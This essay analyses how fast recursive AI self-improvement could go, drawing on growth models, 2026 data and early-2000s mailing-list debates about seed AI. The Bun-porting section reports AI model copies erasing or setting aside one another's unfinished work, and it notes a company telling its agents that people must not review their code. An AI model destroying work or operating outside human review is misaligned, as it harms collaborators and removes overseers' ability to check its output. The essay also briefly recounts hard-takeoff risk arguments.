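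The starting rate matters as much as *r*. If software begins by doubling every month, the ten doublings take about 12 weeks at *r* = 2 and 27 months at *r* = 0.8. In Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They therefore expected progress to jump to a much higher speed first, with *r* determining what happened after that.

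### A spreadsheet without a runaway

Some critics thought the nature of the problem settled the matter without any measurements. In early 2014 Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, wrote two guest posts for the blog of the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross. He pointed out that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still find molecules hard to model, because the work grows steeply with the size of the molecule. The difficulty of designing minds might likewise grow steeply with their intelligence. If it rises with the square of intelligence, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself (the square root of 2 is about 70% of 2).

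The second post included a graph of AI growth under various levels of difficulty. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Naam as saying that the graph came from a spreadsheet by Paul Baumbart, a reader of his blog. Baumbart defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research and assumed that a designer of intelligence 1 could create an AI of intelligence 2. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, intelligence 2 is four times as hard to reach as intelligence 1. On the natural reading of these rules, successive AIs have intelligence 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and none ever passes 4. Naam reported that almost any difficulty steeper than linear prevented a runaway.

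The growth equation supports his conclusion that there would be no runaway. If λ is 1 and total effort rises more steeply than *A*, then β is above 1 and *r* is below 1. But the equation doesn't imply a ceiling. Squared difficulty corresponds to β = 2, and efficiency then goes up by the same amount every year without limit. The spreadsheet levels off because each AI gets one fixed round of work to build its successor from nothing, whereas real researchers start from what earlier researchers found.

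Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, also objected that proofs of intractability usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of an intractable problem, but programmers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities and to within 0.05% of the best route for 1.9 million. Gwern also noted that Naam held the AI's resources fixed, although a capable AI could acquire more computing power. These are good reasons to distrust the comparison with chemistry, but they do not establish a value for β. The novelist Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, aptly compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, whose factors nobody knows precisely enough.

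### What past research has cost

The best-known measurements of how fast ideas get harder to find cover ordinary industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it and called the result research productivity. It fell nearly everywhere they looked. They found that keeping up Moore's Law for computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

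This supports Hanson's premise in his own example, since the chip engineers' tasks did become much harder.

This evidence supports his conclusion less well. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times over roughly the same four decades. That is roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, so *r* for chips is about 5, well above the threshold. If machines had supplied the research effort and chips had needed nothing else, this record would have pointed towards acceleration. Moore's Law held steady partly because the number of engineers grew much more slowly than the power of the chips they designed. Yudkowsky's reply about missing feedback therefore largely fits this case.

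*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that progress can speed up even when each improvement takes more work than the last. Writing, printing and digital networks let more people work in parallel and saved them from repeating what others had done.

AI software is harder to measure because the field is young and the companies keep most of their records private. Davidson and two colleagues assessed the evidence on diminishing returns in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, also from 2025. They concluded that a loop running through software alone would more likely than not accelerate, which requires *r* to be above 1. They thought a loop that also included designing and manufacturing chips would very likely accelerate eventually.

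Cunningham and colleagues show that in steady conditions *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They collected published figures for both. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains are 1.5-fold for small models, 2.5-fold and 3-fold for training large ones, and 10-fold for the whole process of building a model. The figures for research effort show that staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips has grown 3.3-fold a year.

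Estimates of efficiency gains vary too widely to settle how fast a takeoff would be, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose salaries are a third of research spending and computing power is the rest. With staff growing 2.5-fold a year, total research effort then triples each year. If efficiency also triples, *r* is 1. The lowest estimate of efficiency gains gives an *r* of about 0.4, and the highest gives about 2.1. In the table above, the high value corresponds to a takeoff of under three years and the low value to one that takes longer than recorded history.

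Better records would narrow the range but might not be enough. The contributions of researchers and chips are hard to separate in historical records because companies added both at the same time. Ho and Whitfill wrote that the existing debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize" and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

### The length of a generation

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, but in practice somebody has to design, train and test each new AI before it can work on its successor. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time* in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). His *r* is the exponent 1 + λ − β, so its values differ from those above, but it crosses 1 at the same point.

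In the continuous equation, any *r* above 1 sends efficiency to infinity at a finite date. Nobody takes the infinity literally, but the idea of an abrupt explosion comes from it. Ord proves that in a loop with separate steps, this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. In an example the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and the faster computers let them do it again in one year, then in six months, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the second generation takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total time has no limit and efficiency doesn't reach infinity at any finite date. With a fixed generation time, growth can stay faster than exponential for ever and still not reach infinity at any date.

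Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to come close to zero. An AI can rewrite the program that surrounds it in seconds, but a better training method takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI better at research. Ord finds it plausible that AI progress would speed up while automation shortened the loop, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

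In the runaway case of Hanson's list of ideas, the first 10% gain took a month and the AI became a thousand times faster in 21 months. If no gain can take less than a week, the AI reaches that limit after 32 gains, improves by 10% a week from then on, and becomes a thousand times faster in about 26 months. Its speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but at 10% a week it still grows about 140-fold a year. A minimum generation time therefore rules out Yudkowsky's hour only if the minimum is long. Forethought warns in its paper that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year.

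Two of Ord's other results limit what measuring *r* can show. Whether a loop explodes depends on its whole future course, so a value above or below 1 today is evidence but can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% never reaches infinity if the pattern continues, although it looks like the start of a runaway.

The other result concerns the choice of scale. In 2008 Yudkowsky discussed the observation that people gain chess rank in proportion to hours of study, while a program that searches through moves needs exponentially more computing power for the same gains. He took it to show that returns depend on the method of thinking. But chess ratings are logarithmic, and Forethought's paper points out that steady progress in ratings is exponential progress in the odds of beating a given opponent. Someone who says that returns to intelligence diminish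 therefore has to say on what scale, as Hanson in effect demanded when he proposed measuring intelligence by income.

### Readings from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues dropped the assumption that AI does all the research and looked for the point at which the loop would sustain itself, meaning that progress would speed up with no further growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They multiplied *r* by how much total research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and by how much more capable AI becomes when software becomes more efficient. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product is above 1. For instance, if *r* is 1.25 and a 1% rise in capability adds only 0.5% to research effort, perhaps because experiments also need chips, the product is about 0.6 even if the third quantity is 1.

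They quantified this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. They calculated that the loop sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimated the present gain at about 9% per point, or 60% of that threshold. The best score rises by 14 points in a year, so with compounding, research becomes 3.3 times as productive at 9% per point and 7 times as productive at 15%.

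Cunningham and colleagues also reported ample evidence that the figure has been rising, and they did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them had called the calibration "very loose" in a July note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. The 9% estimate is below the 15% threshold, which is a reason to doubt that a runaway has begun but weak evidence about the next few years.

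They expect AI to help with some parts of the work more than others, which could produce a spurt of growth that then fades. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model. If AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other process still uses as much computing power as before. This closely resembles the bottleneck that Yudkowsky described in 1998 and expected to find in the program's overall design. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect AI to help less with new architectures than with tasks such as making a finished model run faster, where checking a result takes few resources.

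In September 2026 Naam returned to the subject in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, using data instead of the spreadsheet. He wrote that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Part of his evidence was that OpenAI's models could reliably do only short pieces of the company's research without help. He still expected very rapid progress, and he noted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

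Both Naam and Cunningham's group think the loop is below the threshold, but they disagree on how far below. If it is at 60% of the required strength, it needs to become about 1.7 times stronger, much less than Naam's 5 to 10 times. If the loop is getting stronger, the smaller gap could close much sooner.

According to Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this training have improved by 6 points a year. A new idea thus coincided with a faster but constant rate of progress, the pattern Hanson thought breakthroughs usually follow. This supports him only mildly, because a straight line on this index could be an accelerating curve on another scale.

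Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes mixed evidence from later that autumn. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR examined unpublished data from the AI company Anthropic and found that growth in training compute did not explain an acceleration there in late 2025. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by the time of the report. This guess relies on Anthropic's own capability index, which outsiders cannot check.

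These findings are consistent with each other. More AI labour raises the growth rate even when *r* is below 1, just as hiring more people would. For the loop to sustain itself, the extra progress must also bring in enough new research effort to outpace the growing difficulty of research. To test for that, outsiders would need to know how fast software efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI as a researcher.

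## The objection that a mind is too complex to redesign

In the growth equation, ideas get harder to find at a smooth rate, so a low value of *r* slows the loop without stopping it. Eugene Leitl argued in February 2002, in the SL4 thread on milestones for a seed AI, that a *complexity barrier* could stop it. This barrier is a claimed limit on how complicated a system a person, a team or an AI can design and safely change. Goertzel disagreed, as did Samantha Atkins, who posted on both lists.

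### Leitl's ceiling

Leitl wrote that there is a limit to how complex a system one person can build. The limit differs from person to person, and he called his own "quite low". He thought a group's limit was not dramatically higher than an individual's, and that a large group's could even be lower. Atkins quoted this in her reply of 27 February. Leitl called these limits "basic software engineering knowledge" and predicted that engineers who wrote an AI explicitly, without evolutionary or other random methods, would fall short because general intelligence is not a property of a simple system.

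He gave no mechanism, but the usual one is that possible connections multiply faster than parts. *software and its discontents part 2 complexity* (2023), an essay on why programs have become harder to build, defines complexity as the number of distinct parts in a system and the connections between them. A system of *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten parts make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so a system with ten times as many parts has 110 times as many pairs that can interfere. A programmer who changes one part has 99 others to check in the larger system, compared with 9 in the smaller one.

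The same count applies to people. If every pair of colleagues needs half an hour a week to keep their work consistent, each member of a team of ten spends 4.5 hours a week on this. Each member of a team of a hundred would spend 49.5 hours, leaving no time to write anything, so a large group can have a lower ceiling than a small one.

Leitl wanted to evolve an AI instead of writing one by hand. In May 2000 he told the Extropians list that a process can produce code more complex than itself, since otherwise people would not exist. Artificial evolution had already designed circuits on reprogrammable chips that were more compact than human designs, though he admitted that the method did not yet scale to very complex tasks. He wanted to start with a population of small programs that alter other programs, and let them alter each other. Most random changes to machine code crash the program, and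 nobody knew how to write a rule for changing code that avoided this, so he wanted the computer to discover one. In July 2001 he added that such a project would need a lot of hardware.

Leitl doubted Yudkowsky's approach. In *Milestones for GISAI*, an August 2001 message to SL4, Yudkowsky set the first two milestones for a seed AI. The parts should first work in isolation, and then all work together to create one "choreographed" thought that the programmers had planned exactly in advance. If Leitl was right about the ceiling, the second milestone was much harder, because the links between parts begin to matter at that stage.

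On 19 February 2002, Leitl asked the Extropians list how a seed AI could improve itself without evolutionary methods. He said the effects of a change might appear only decades later, and that the seed might lack the computing power to predict them.

### Subsystems, seeds and a simpler language

Atkins agreed that software was a serious problem. A month before the thread, in a passage that Leitl quoted, she had called it the most significant technological bottleneck to the Singularity. But she thought designers could get past the ceiling by dividing a system into subsystems, as long as each subsystem and the interactions between them were below it.

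A hundred parts have 4,950 possible links between pairs. Dividing the parts into ten groups of ten leaves 45 links inside each group, or 450 in all. If the groups interact only as whole units, there are another 45 links between groups, which brings the total to 495, a tenth of the original number.

The saving depends on where the designer draws the boundaries, and Atkins said that really good systems need a really good architect. She also thought it was hard to make a system more complex without more and more meetings and documentation. Tools for automating that work had so far been of only limited help.

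*Simplicity is Wonderful, But Not a Requirement* gives Windows, OS X and Linux as examples of operating systems with over ten million lines of code. At a hundred lines a day, one person would need more than 270 years to write that much. Leitl was therefore wrong if he meant that teams can build little more than an individual can. But an operating system divides fairly cleanly into parts, since the code that runs a printer hardly depends on the code that draws windows, and nobody in 2002 knew whether a mind would divide as cleanly.

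Atkins replied to Leitl's prediction about hand-written AI, "So we do a seed." People would write a program small enough for them to design, and it would then grow beyond what they could design themselves. But the seed may already contain most of the difficulty. Eight days earlier, Yudkowsky had guessed that 80% of the effort in building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, with 10% for making it self-improving and 10% for making it friendly. Atkins's reply works only if the seed can be much simpler than the mind it becomes. Leitl thought that evolution could start from something that simple, but he doubted that a hand-designed program could.

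Goertzel had a more concrete plan for his system, Novamente. At first it would rewrite its *schemas*, the programs that controlled its thinking, rather than its C++ source code. The schemas would be written in a simpler internal language called Sasha. In the first version a schema would run about 100 times slower than equivalent C++, and he believed a second design would reduce this to about 10 times. He thought a tenfold slowdown was acceptable if it kept the complexity manageable.

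A simpler programming language helps by removing links between parts of a program. In C++, almost any two parts can affect each other, because a mistake in one can overwrite memory that the other relies on. A restricted language can rule out most such mistakes, so a self-modifying program has fewer ways to break itself.

Leitl objected that a system needs more resources when it starts to improve itself, so its designers should be careful not to waste them. Atkins answered that writing the code and making it fast were separate jobs. She argued that people and the AI should work in a clear, expressive language, and that automatic tools could later turn the result into fast code. She seems right, since compilers already did much of that translation.

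The plan's more serious weakness was that it left the underlying C++ unchanged, along with any learning methods written in it. *Self-Programming = Learning about* (2011) describes a similar arrangement nine years later in OpenCog, Goertzel's next system. Programmers could write its core processes as schemas, or as C++ or Python code that the system could not yet modify through learning.

Atkins also conceded that even human experts had little method for changing software to meet a goal. They could optimise small pieces and had rules of thumb and some formal tests, but good designers otherwise relied on softer, "even artistic" considerations. An AI's programmers therefore had no reliable procedure to give it.

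But she thought that most software could become ten times better, in speed and other respects, without much specialised knowledge. People leave it alone because they know how the existing version behaves and do not want to risk breaking it, or to have to prove that they have not. If she was right, much of the apparent barrier is the work of checking changes, and a machine can do a good deal of it.

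### Whether a smarter program is harder to improve

Each improvement an AI makes to itself can also complicate the program it has to understand. In *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, Finney (1999) told the Extropians list about a program from Perry's doctoral research in 1984. One copy of the program adjusted and tested a second copy, and the improved copy then took over the adjusting. After two or three rounds, the program could find nothing more to improve.

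Finney suggested measuring such a program by its "intelligence gain", the percentage by which a change makes it smarter divided by the percentage by which it becomes more complicated. A program that becomes 50% smarter and only 25% more complicated has a gain of 2, and each step prepares it for a larger one. If it becomes 10% smarter but 20% more complicated, its gain is 0.5, and the task of improving itself is growing faster than its ability to do it.

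Counting the links between parts gives a rough estimate of the gain. Suppose ability rises in proportion to the number of parts, and any two parts can interact. Going from 100 parts to 110 adds 10% to ability but raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 5,995, or 21%, so the gain is a little under 0.5. If the parts are instead arranged in groups of ten, adding an eleventh group raises the number of pairs from 495 to 550, or 11%, and the gain is 0.9. In this simple case, Atkins's subsystems would bring a self-improving program close to the threshold but not over it.

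Finney pointed out that the gain could change as a program grows from below human intelligence to far above it. If the gain fell well below 1 at any stage, the program would stop there or make "slow and tedious" progress. Slow progress seems more likely, since a gain below 1 resembles the slow case of Hanson's list of ideas, in which the steps get longer but never stop. Nobody can yet calculate the gain of a real program, because neither intelligence nor complexity has an agreed unit.

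The phrase "complexity barrier" is older than the mailing lists. Hall (2007) writes in *Self-improving AI* that the mathematician John von Neumann used it for the obstacle a machine would have to overcome to improve itself without limit, and that this problem led him to study machines that copy themselves. Living cells reproduce, although no factory can build another factory like itself. Hall took this as a warning against assuming that something is impossible because engineers have never done it.

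Hall made a similar point about evolution. As organisms become more complex, the number of possible changes to them grows, so a blind search should have stopped finding useful ones at the stage of single cells. Since it did not, he inferred that some unknown feature of biology keeps the search manageable. But genetic programming, which evolves software much as Leitl wanted, had reached a limit on complexity. By 2007, researchers had good evidence of a barrier for the methods they had tried, though evolution had passed it.

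Hall disagreed with Leitl about groups. A single scientist has a limited memory and lifespan and may get stuck in one way of thinking, but Hall saw no upper limit on what the scientific community could learn. Both men could be right, because a programming team needs more coordination than a scientific community. Programmers working on one product have to keep all its parts compatible, while a chemist can use a physicist's published result without speaking to the physicist. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement would take a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and that any takeoff would therefore be slower than people had imagined. His prediction that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers" now looks poor.

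### Szegedy on lower bounds

In the same thread, Christian Szegedy, writing from the University of Bonn, doubted that Goertzel's three kinds of self-modification could be compared mathematically. Goertzel had said that the three kinds, which ranged from learning new ways to learn up to replacing the neurons themselves, could be defined mathematically.

Two systems can differ in what they can compute or in how efficiently they compute it. He ruled out the first kind of difference in nearly all cases, because almost any reasonably complex system is a universal computer, which can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. To show a difference in efficiency, Goertzel would have to choose some tasks, define a measure of efficiency and prove that the systems differed on it.

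Timing a program shows only that a system can do a task at least that fast. To show that the system cannot do better, a mathematician needs a *lower bound*, a proof that no program could finish in fewer steps. Szegedy called proving a lower bound almost impossible for most systems and tasks. Even experts guess wrong about simple cases. In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers always takes about *n*² steps, and within about a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a faster method.

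*Self-Programming = Learning about* gives another reason to doubt that Yudkowsky's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement is precise. The same ten processes can be fixed machinery in one design and editable content in another, so an identical change counts as self-programming in the first and as learning in the second. The distinction therefore depends on what the observer counts as machinery.

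Szegedy's argument is equally a problem for sceptics who claim that complexity would stop an AI from improving itself, which he did not claim. They too would need a lower bound to prove that no program could redesign a mind above a certain complexity. Both sides therefore have to rely on experiments.

### The argument from computational complexity

*Computational complexity*, a different idea from Leitl's, describes how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Some writers have used it to argue that even a very capable AI would change little. As Gwern summarizes their argument, the work grows explosively for most tasks an intelligent agent faces, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals and earns only slightly greater rewards, which have only small effects in the long run.

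Ramez Naam raised a related objection, that difficulty rises steeply with intelligence. Nathan Myhrvold similarly argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who work on them need not fear for their jobs. Gwern replied that chess and Go are hard in the same technical sense, yet computers have overtaken people at both.

Gwern disputes nearly every step of the argument. He objects, among other things, that complexity classes leave out the speed of the computer and the quality of the code. Better code and specialised chips can bring gains of several orders of magnitude, which he thinks would let an AI handle problems several times larger. How much larger depends on how the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, a computer 1,000 times faster can solve problems about 32 times as large. If it doubles with each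 added element, the same computer can handle only about ten more elements.

Gwern is more persuasive about the value of small advantages. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016. By the standard formula, Komodo would win about 94% of games against him and about 99.8% of five-game matches. An AI that was only somewhat better at each decision could be almost certain to win a long contest. Gwern also notes that an AI would never have to accept a less intelligent successor, as in Naam's example, because it could copy itself.

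These replies are enough to reject the claim that complexity theory makes powerful AI impossible or unimportant. They do not address Leitl's objection, which was about how many interacting parts a designer can understand. A program may run quickly and still have so many interacting parts that nobody can change it safely.

### What training changed

Leitl's prediction about hand-written AI has held up well. The developers of today's leading systems write a training program rather than rules for thinking, and the program gradually adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network to improve its answers. Many researchers concluded from this that the methods that seem to scale without limit are "search and learning", a well-known statement that geohot (2024) quotes in *where the bitter lesson ends*.

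He was only partly right about the alternative. Training uses random samples of data, so it fits his broad description of "stochastic" methods. But the standard method calculates which way to move each number in the network, while evolution makes random changes and keeps the ones that work. Evolution's method would be far too slow for a network with billions of numbers.

Training also changes what a self-improving AI has to understand. It can change the training program or the data, train a new network and test whether it is better, without knowing what each number in its own network does. The training program is ordinary software and far simpler than the network it produces, so the AI might be able to understand it even if the finished mind is far too complex to understand. Atkins hoped for something close to this from a seed.

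Human researchers already work like this. For years they have made language models much better while understanding little of what happens inside them, which is good evidence that a mind can be improved even if it is too complicated to understand. But researchers often can't predict what a change will do, so they have to test it, which takes time and computing power. They also can't read through a finished network to check that it has no hidden faults. Leitl's barrier may therefore still limit how safely an AI can redesign itself, even if it does not stop the AI from getting more capable.

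### Large software projects in 2026

The code around a neural network can still become too complicated to manage, and there is recent evidence on this. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used an AI model to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives Bun's size as 535,496 lines and estimates that the translation, which took 11 days, would have taken a small team of engineers a full year.

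He first spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. For the full job he ran up to 64 copies of the model at once. One copy translated a file, and at least two others reviewed the result. The reviewers saw only the changed code and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled cleanly but would have freed the same memory twice.

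The copies had trouble working together, as Leitl would have expected. About two minutes into the first full run, some began using commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and split the copies into four groups, each with its own working version of the code. His remedy was much like the one Atkins had proposed.

Bun also had an easy way to show that a change had broken nothing, which Atkins thought most software lacked. Its test suite makes about a million checks and does not depend on the language Bun is written in, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, so he has an interest in the project looking good. But Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Anthropic's programming tool and concluded that the new version was already running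 on millions of devices.

The port is strong evidence that an AI can change half a million lines of code. It is much weaker evidence about redesign, because Sumner deliberately kept Bun's architecture and behaviour the same. The old code specified what each new file should do. An AI redesigning itself to be more intelligent has no such specification, and its tests have to measure an ability that no earlier version had.

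Results from ordinary software development are less dramatic. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. They found that AI tools had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Complexity could be one reason releases rose less than coding, since new code has to fit with existing code, but companies may also have had no reason to release more often.

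*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines where the extra work goes. The study followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the researchers regard its results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

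Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept rising with experience, but it approached double only in the tenth month. The gain was larger in code collections started since 2022 and barely present in older ones. This fits the complexity objection, because old code tends to have more hidden links and fewer people who remember them. But newer projects may also involve more of the new, self-contained work that AI does well, and the study by He and colleagues did not assign the tools at random.

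Meanwhile the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Automated review soon covered more of the changes than human review did. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports the same pressure elsewhere. Developers described larger and more numerous changes, fatigue, and shallow or skipped reviews. One company, StrongDM, tells its AI agents that people must not review the code.

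The limited capacity of human reviewers is a reason to expect slow progress only while companies insist on keeping them, because a fully automated loop would not have to wait for them. It is harder to establish whether automated checks are good enough to replace them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers reversed or repaired accepted changes no more often than before. This is encouraging, but the data end in April 2026, the month in which output finally approached double, and faults in a complicated system can take much longer to appear.

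## The objection that an AI must first learn from people

Goertzel thought an AI would have to learn a great deal from people before it could redesign itself, because he thought rewriting your own code to become more intelligent was harder than mastering a human language. He therefore expected an AI to understand what people say and write, and to absorb many of their ways of thinking, well before it could make large changes to itself. Yudkowsky expected the opposite order. They argued about it on SL4 in June 2002, in the "Seed AI" branch of the thread "How hard a Singularity?".

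### Language or code first

Goertzel expected the AI to pick up "a network of interrelated thought-patterns" by solving problems together with people, who would not need to be able to describe these patterns. He gave the example of mathematical proof, where textbooks seldom explain which strategy tends to work in which situation, but everyone who learns advanced mathematics learns this by reading proofs and asking questions about them. Programmers likewise learn from other people's code, from practice and from experienced colleagues, and they have had little success turning what they know into explicit rules. A beginner with no code to read and no colleagues would have to invent every method alone and would learn far more slowly.

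Yudkowsky asked what algorithm could extract abstract patterns of thought from a record of what people had said. He predicted that "nothing will happen" if Goertzel did not know in advance how this would work. He also doubted that people learn thought-patterns from each other at all. Goertzel answered that Novamente's general method for learning schemas would handle it, since learning a way to think is much like learning a way to act, but he gave no evidence that the method was good enough. He argued more convincingly that people do learn thought-patterns from each other, since someone who tried to prove a hard theorem in number theory without any strategy from earlier proofs would almost certainly fail.

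Yudkowsky thought that code was a far easier subject for an AI than language. An AI "lives right next to source code", he wrote, while human language is in another galaxy by comparison. An AI can experiment on code and gain experience quickly. For example, it can rewrite a sorting routine, run both versions on a million lists and find out within seconds which is faster, but it can't learn what people mean by "embarrassed" by experimenting on itself. Code also doesn't refer to an outside world that the AI cannot inspect. When working on code, the AI can find its own solutions and think in its own concepts instead of ones that suit human senses.

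Yudkowsky had gone further on the Extropians list in July 1999, when he wrote that self-improvement breaks down into so many different subproblems that an AI needs no other kind of problem. He said programmers might add other subjects as a source of analogies, much as hackers learn programming languages they will never use, but he did not think this was necessary.

Goertzel accepted that an AI is close to its code but said that code is much more complicated than language. His example was a sentence saying that each man owns a dog "whom every girl likes to call by a special pet name". A reader has to work out that the dog depends on the man and that the name may depend on the man, the dog and the girl. Such sentences are rare in English, but programmers write the equivalent all the time. He asked only that the AI communicate acceptably in English and ask about what it did not understand. He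 expected it to pass for a human much later, because he thought it was harder for an intelligence to simulate another than to be itself.

Part of Goertzel's evidence was that most people can't program. That reflects the limits of human brains more than the difficulty of programming, since people are also bad at long division, which is trivial for a computer. But the advantages Yudkowsky described apply best to small changes with an obvious measure of success, such as speed. To tell whether a rewrite has made it more intelligent, an AI needs a test of intelligence, and many of the abilities worth testing concern the outside world. An AI that knew only code could become very good at making itself fast without knowing what else to aim for.

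### How the order affects a takeoff

In May 2001 Yudkowsky described two paths to superintelligence. On the fast path, an AI passes a threshold and soon "flashes off" to superintelligence. On the slow path, it reaches human level and stays there for decades. He reported that a significant faction thought the slow path was silly. Atkins thought the fast path assumed a lot of magic.

The order of learning affects which path an AI takes because it affects where the threshold for self-redesign is. Suppose an AI's ability doubles every year while people teach it, and every month once it can redesign itself. Suppose also that it is near human level from half to eight times human ability, a range of four doublings. If it can redesign itself from the start of that range, it passes through in four months. If it can redesign itself only at the end, it takes four years. If the threshold is exactly at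 human level, it takes one year and three months.

On Yudkowsky's route, the AI might look unimpressive until shortly before the end, because it would be good at rewriting itself but bad at conversation and most other things people notice. On Goertzel's route, people would work beside a roughly human-level AI for years and have time to study it. Goertzel wrote that the gap between human and vastly superhuman intelligence would be smaller if Yudkowsky's approach succeeded first, and Yudkowsky answered, "Quite." Goertzel added that he thought Yudkowsky's approach was very unlikely to produce a seed AI in the foreseeable future, though he would be happy to be proved wrong.

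This agreement covers only the passage through human level. Yudkowsky's route could take longer overall if an AI that learns little from people needs decades to reach the threshold. Goertzel's order also does not limit what happens after the threshold, so a long education could still be followed by a very fast rise.

### Whether intelligent behaviour has to be learned

In October 2002 the argument turned to the more basic question of whether intelligent behaviour can be programmed. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin at Madison had written a book called *Super-Intelligent Machines*. The publisher's notice, forwarded to a humanities computing email list in *new Kluwer books* (McCarty, 2002), describes machines that mimic the learning structures of human brains. Goertzel posted four of Hibbard's claims to SL4. The first was that intelligent behaviour cannot be programmed and that a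 machine has to learn it through reinforcement, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely.

James Rogers, another SL4 member, called this nonsensical. In *Re: New Singularity-relevant book*, Rogers (2002) argued that Hibbard had confused intelligence with knowledge. A machine needs some intelligence before it can learn, so its designers have to build that initial intelligence in. He also thought that people can obviously program intelligent behaviour, though doing so becomes unwise for very complex tasks. He saw nothing special about human brains, because any system that can learn would have the properties that Hibbard wanted to copy.

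Hibbard replied the same day that he had said intelligent behaviours, not intelligence itself, are learned. He conceded that "cannot" was perhaps too absolute but insisted that his claim was true in practice. He wrote that a fully programmed version would be only slightly less absurd than the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book without understanding the language.

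After this correction the two positions are compatible. A person can write the learning method, as Rogers said, while the machine learns its behaviour, as Hibbard said. Today's developers divide the work in the same way. But if a seed AI gets most of its ability from learning, improving its source code only makes it a better learner. It then has to repeat some or all of its education before it benefits.

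Hibbard also wanted people to take part in that education, with human happiness reinforcing a machine's behaviour and human unhappiness discouraging it. Rogers, who disliked most of the rest of the proposal, agreed that using an external guide like this was much smarter than copying animal emotions. AI companies later did something similar on a smaller scale, using people's ratings of a model's answers as the reward.

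### Too unintelligent to transform itself

Goertzel returned to the subject in a dispute with supporters of the Singularity Institute. His 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, set out his objections to the institute's view of AI research. As he reconstructed the institute's argument, an advanced AI without a provably safe design would probably have a hard takeoff and end up with values that left no place for people. He thought the reasoning made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them.

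He rejected a hard takeoff in a comment that others quoted during the dispute. He argued that the first human-level systems would not massively increase their own intelligence because "they won't be smart enough to do that!" He said the only people he knew who gave a "toddler-level" AI a meaningful chance of doing so had links to the institute.

The remark is much more plausible about a toddler-level AI than about a human-level one, and Yudkowsky's 2002 paper had itself predicted poor results from a young AI. Whether a human-level AI could redesign itself depends on which humans it matches. An AI only as able as an average adult could not, because an average adult cannot design an AI, but one as able as the people who built it could presumably continue their work, as Yudkowsky had argued.

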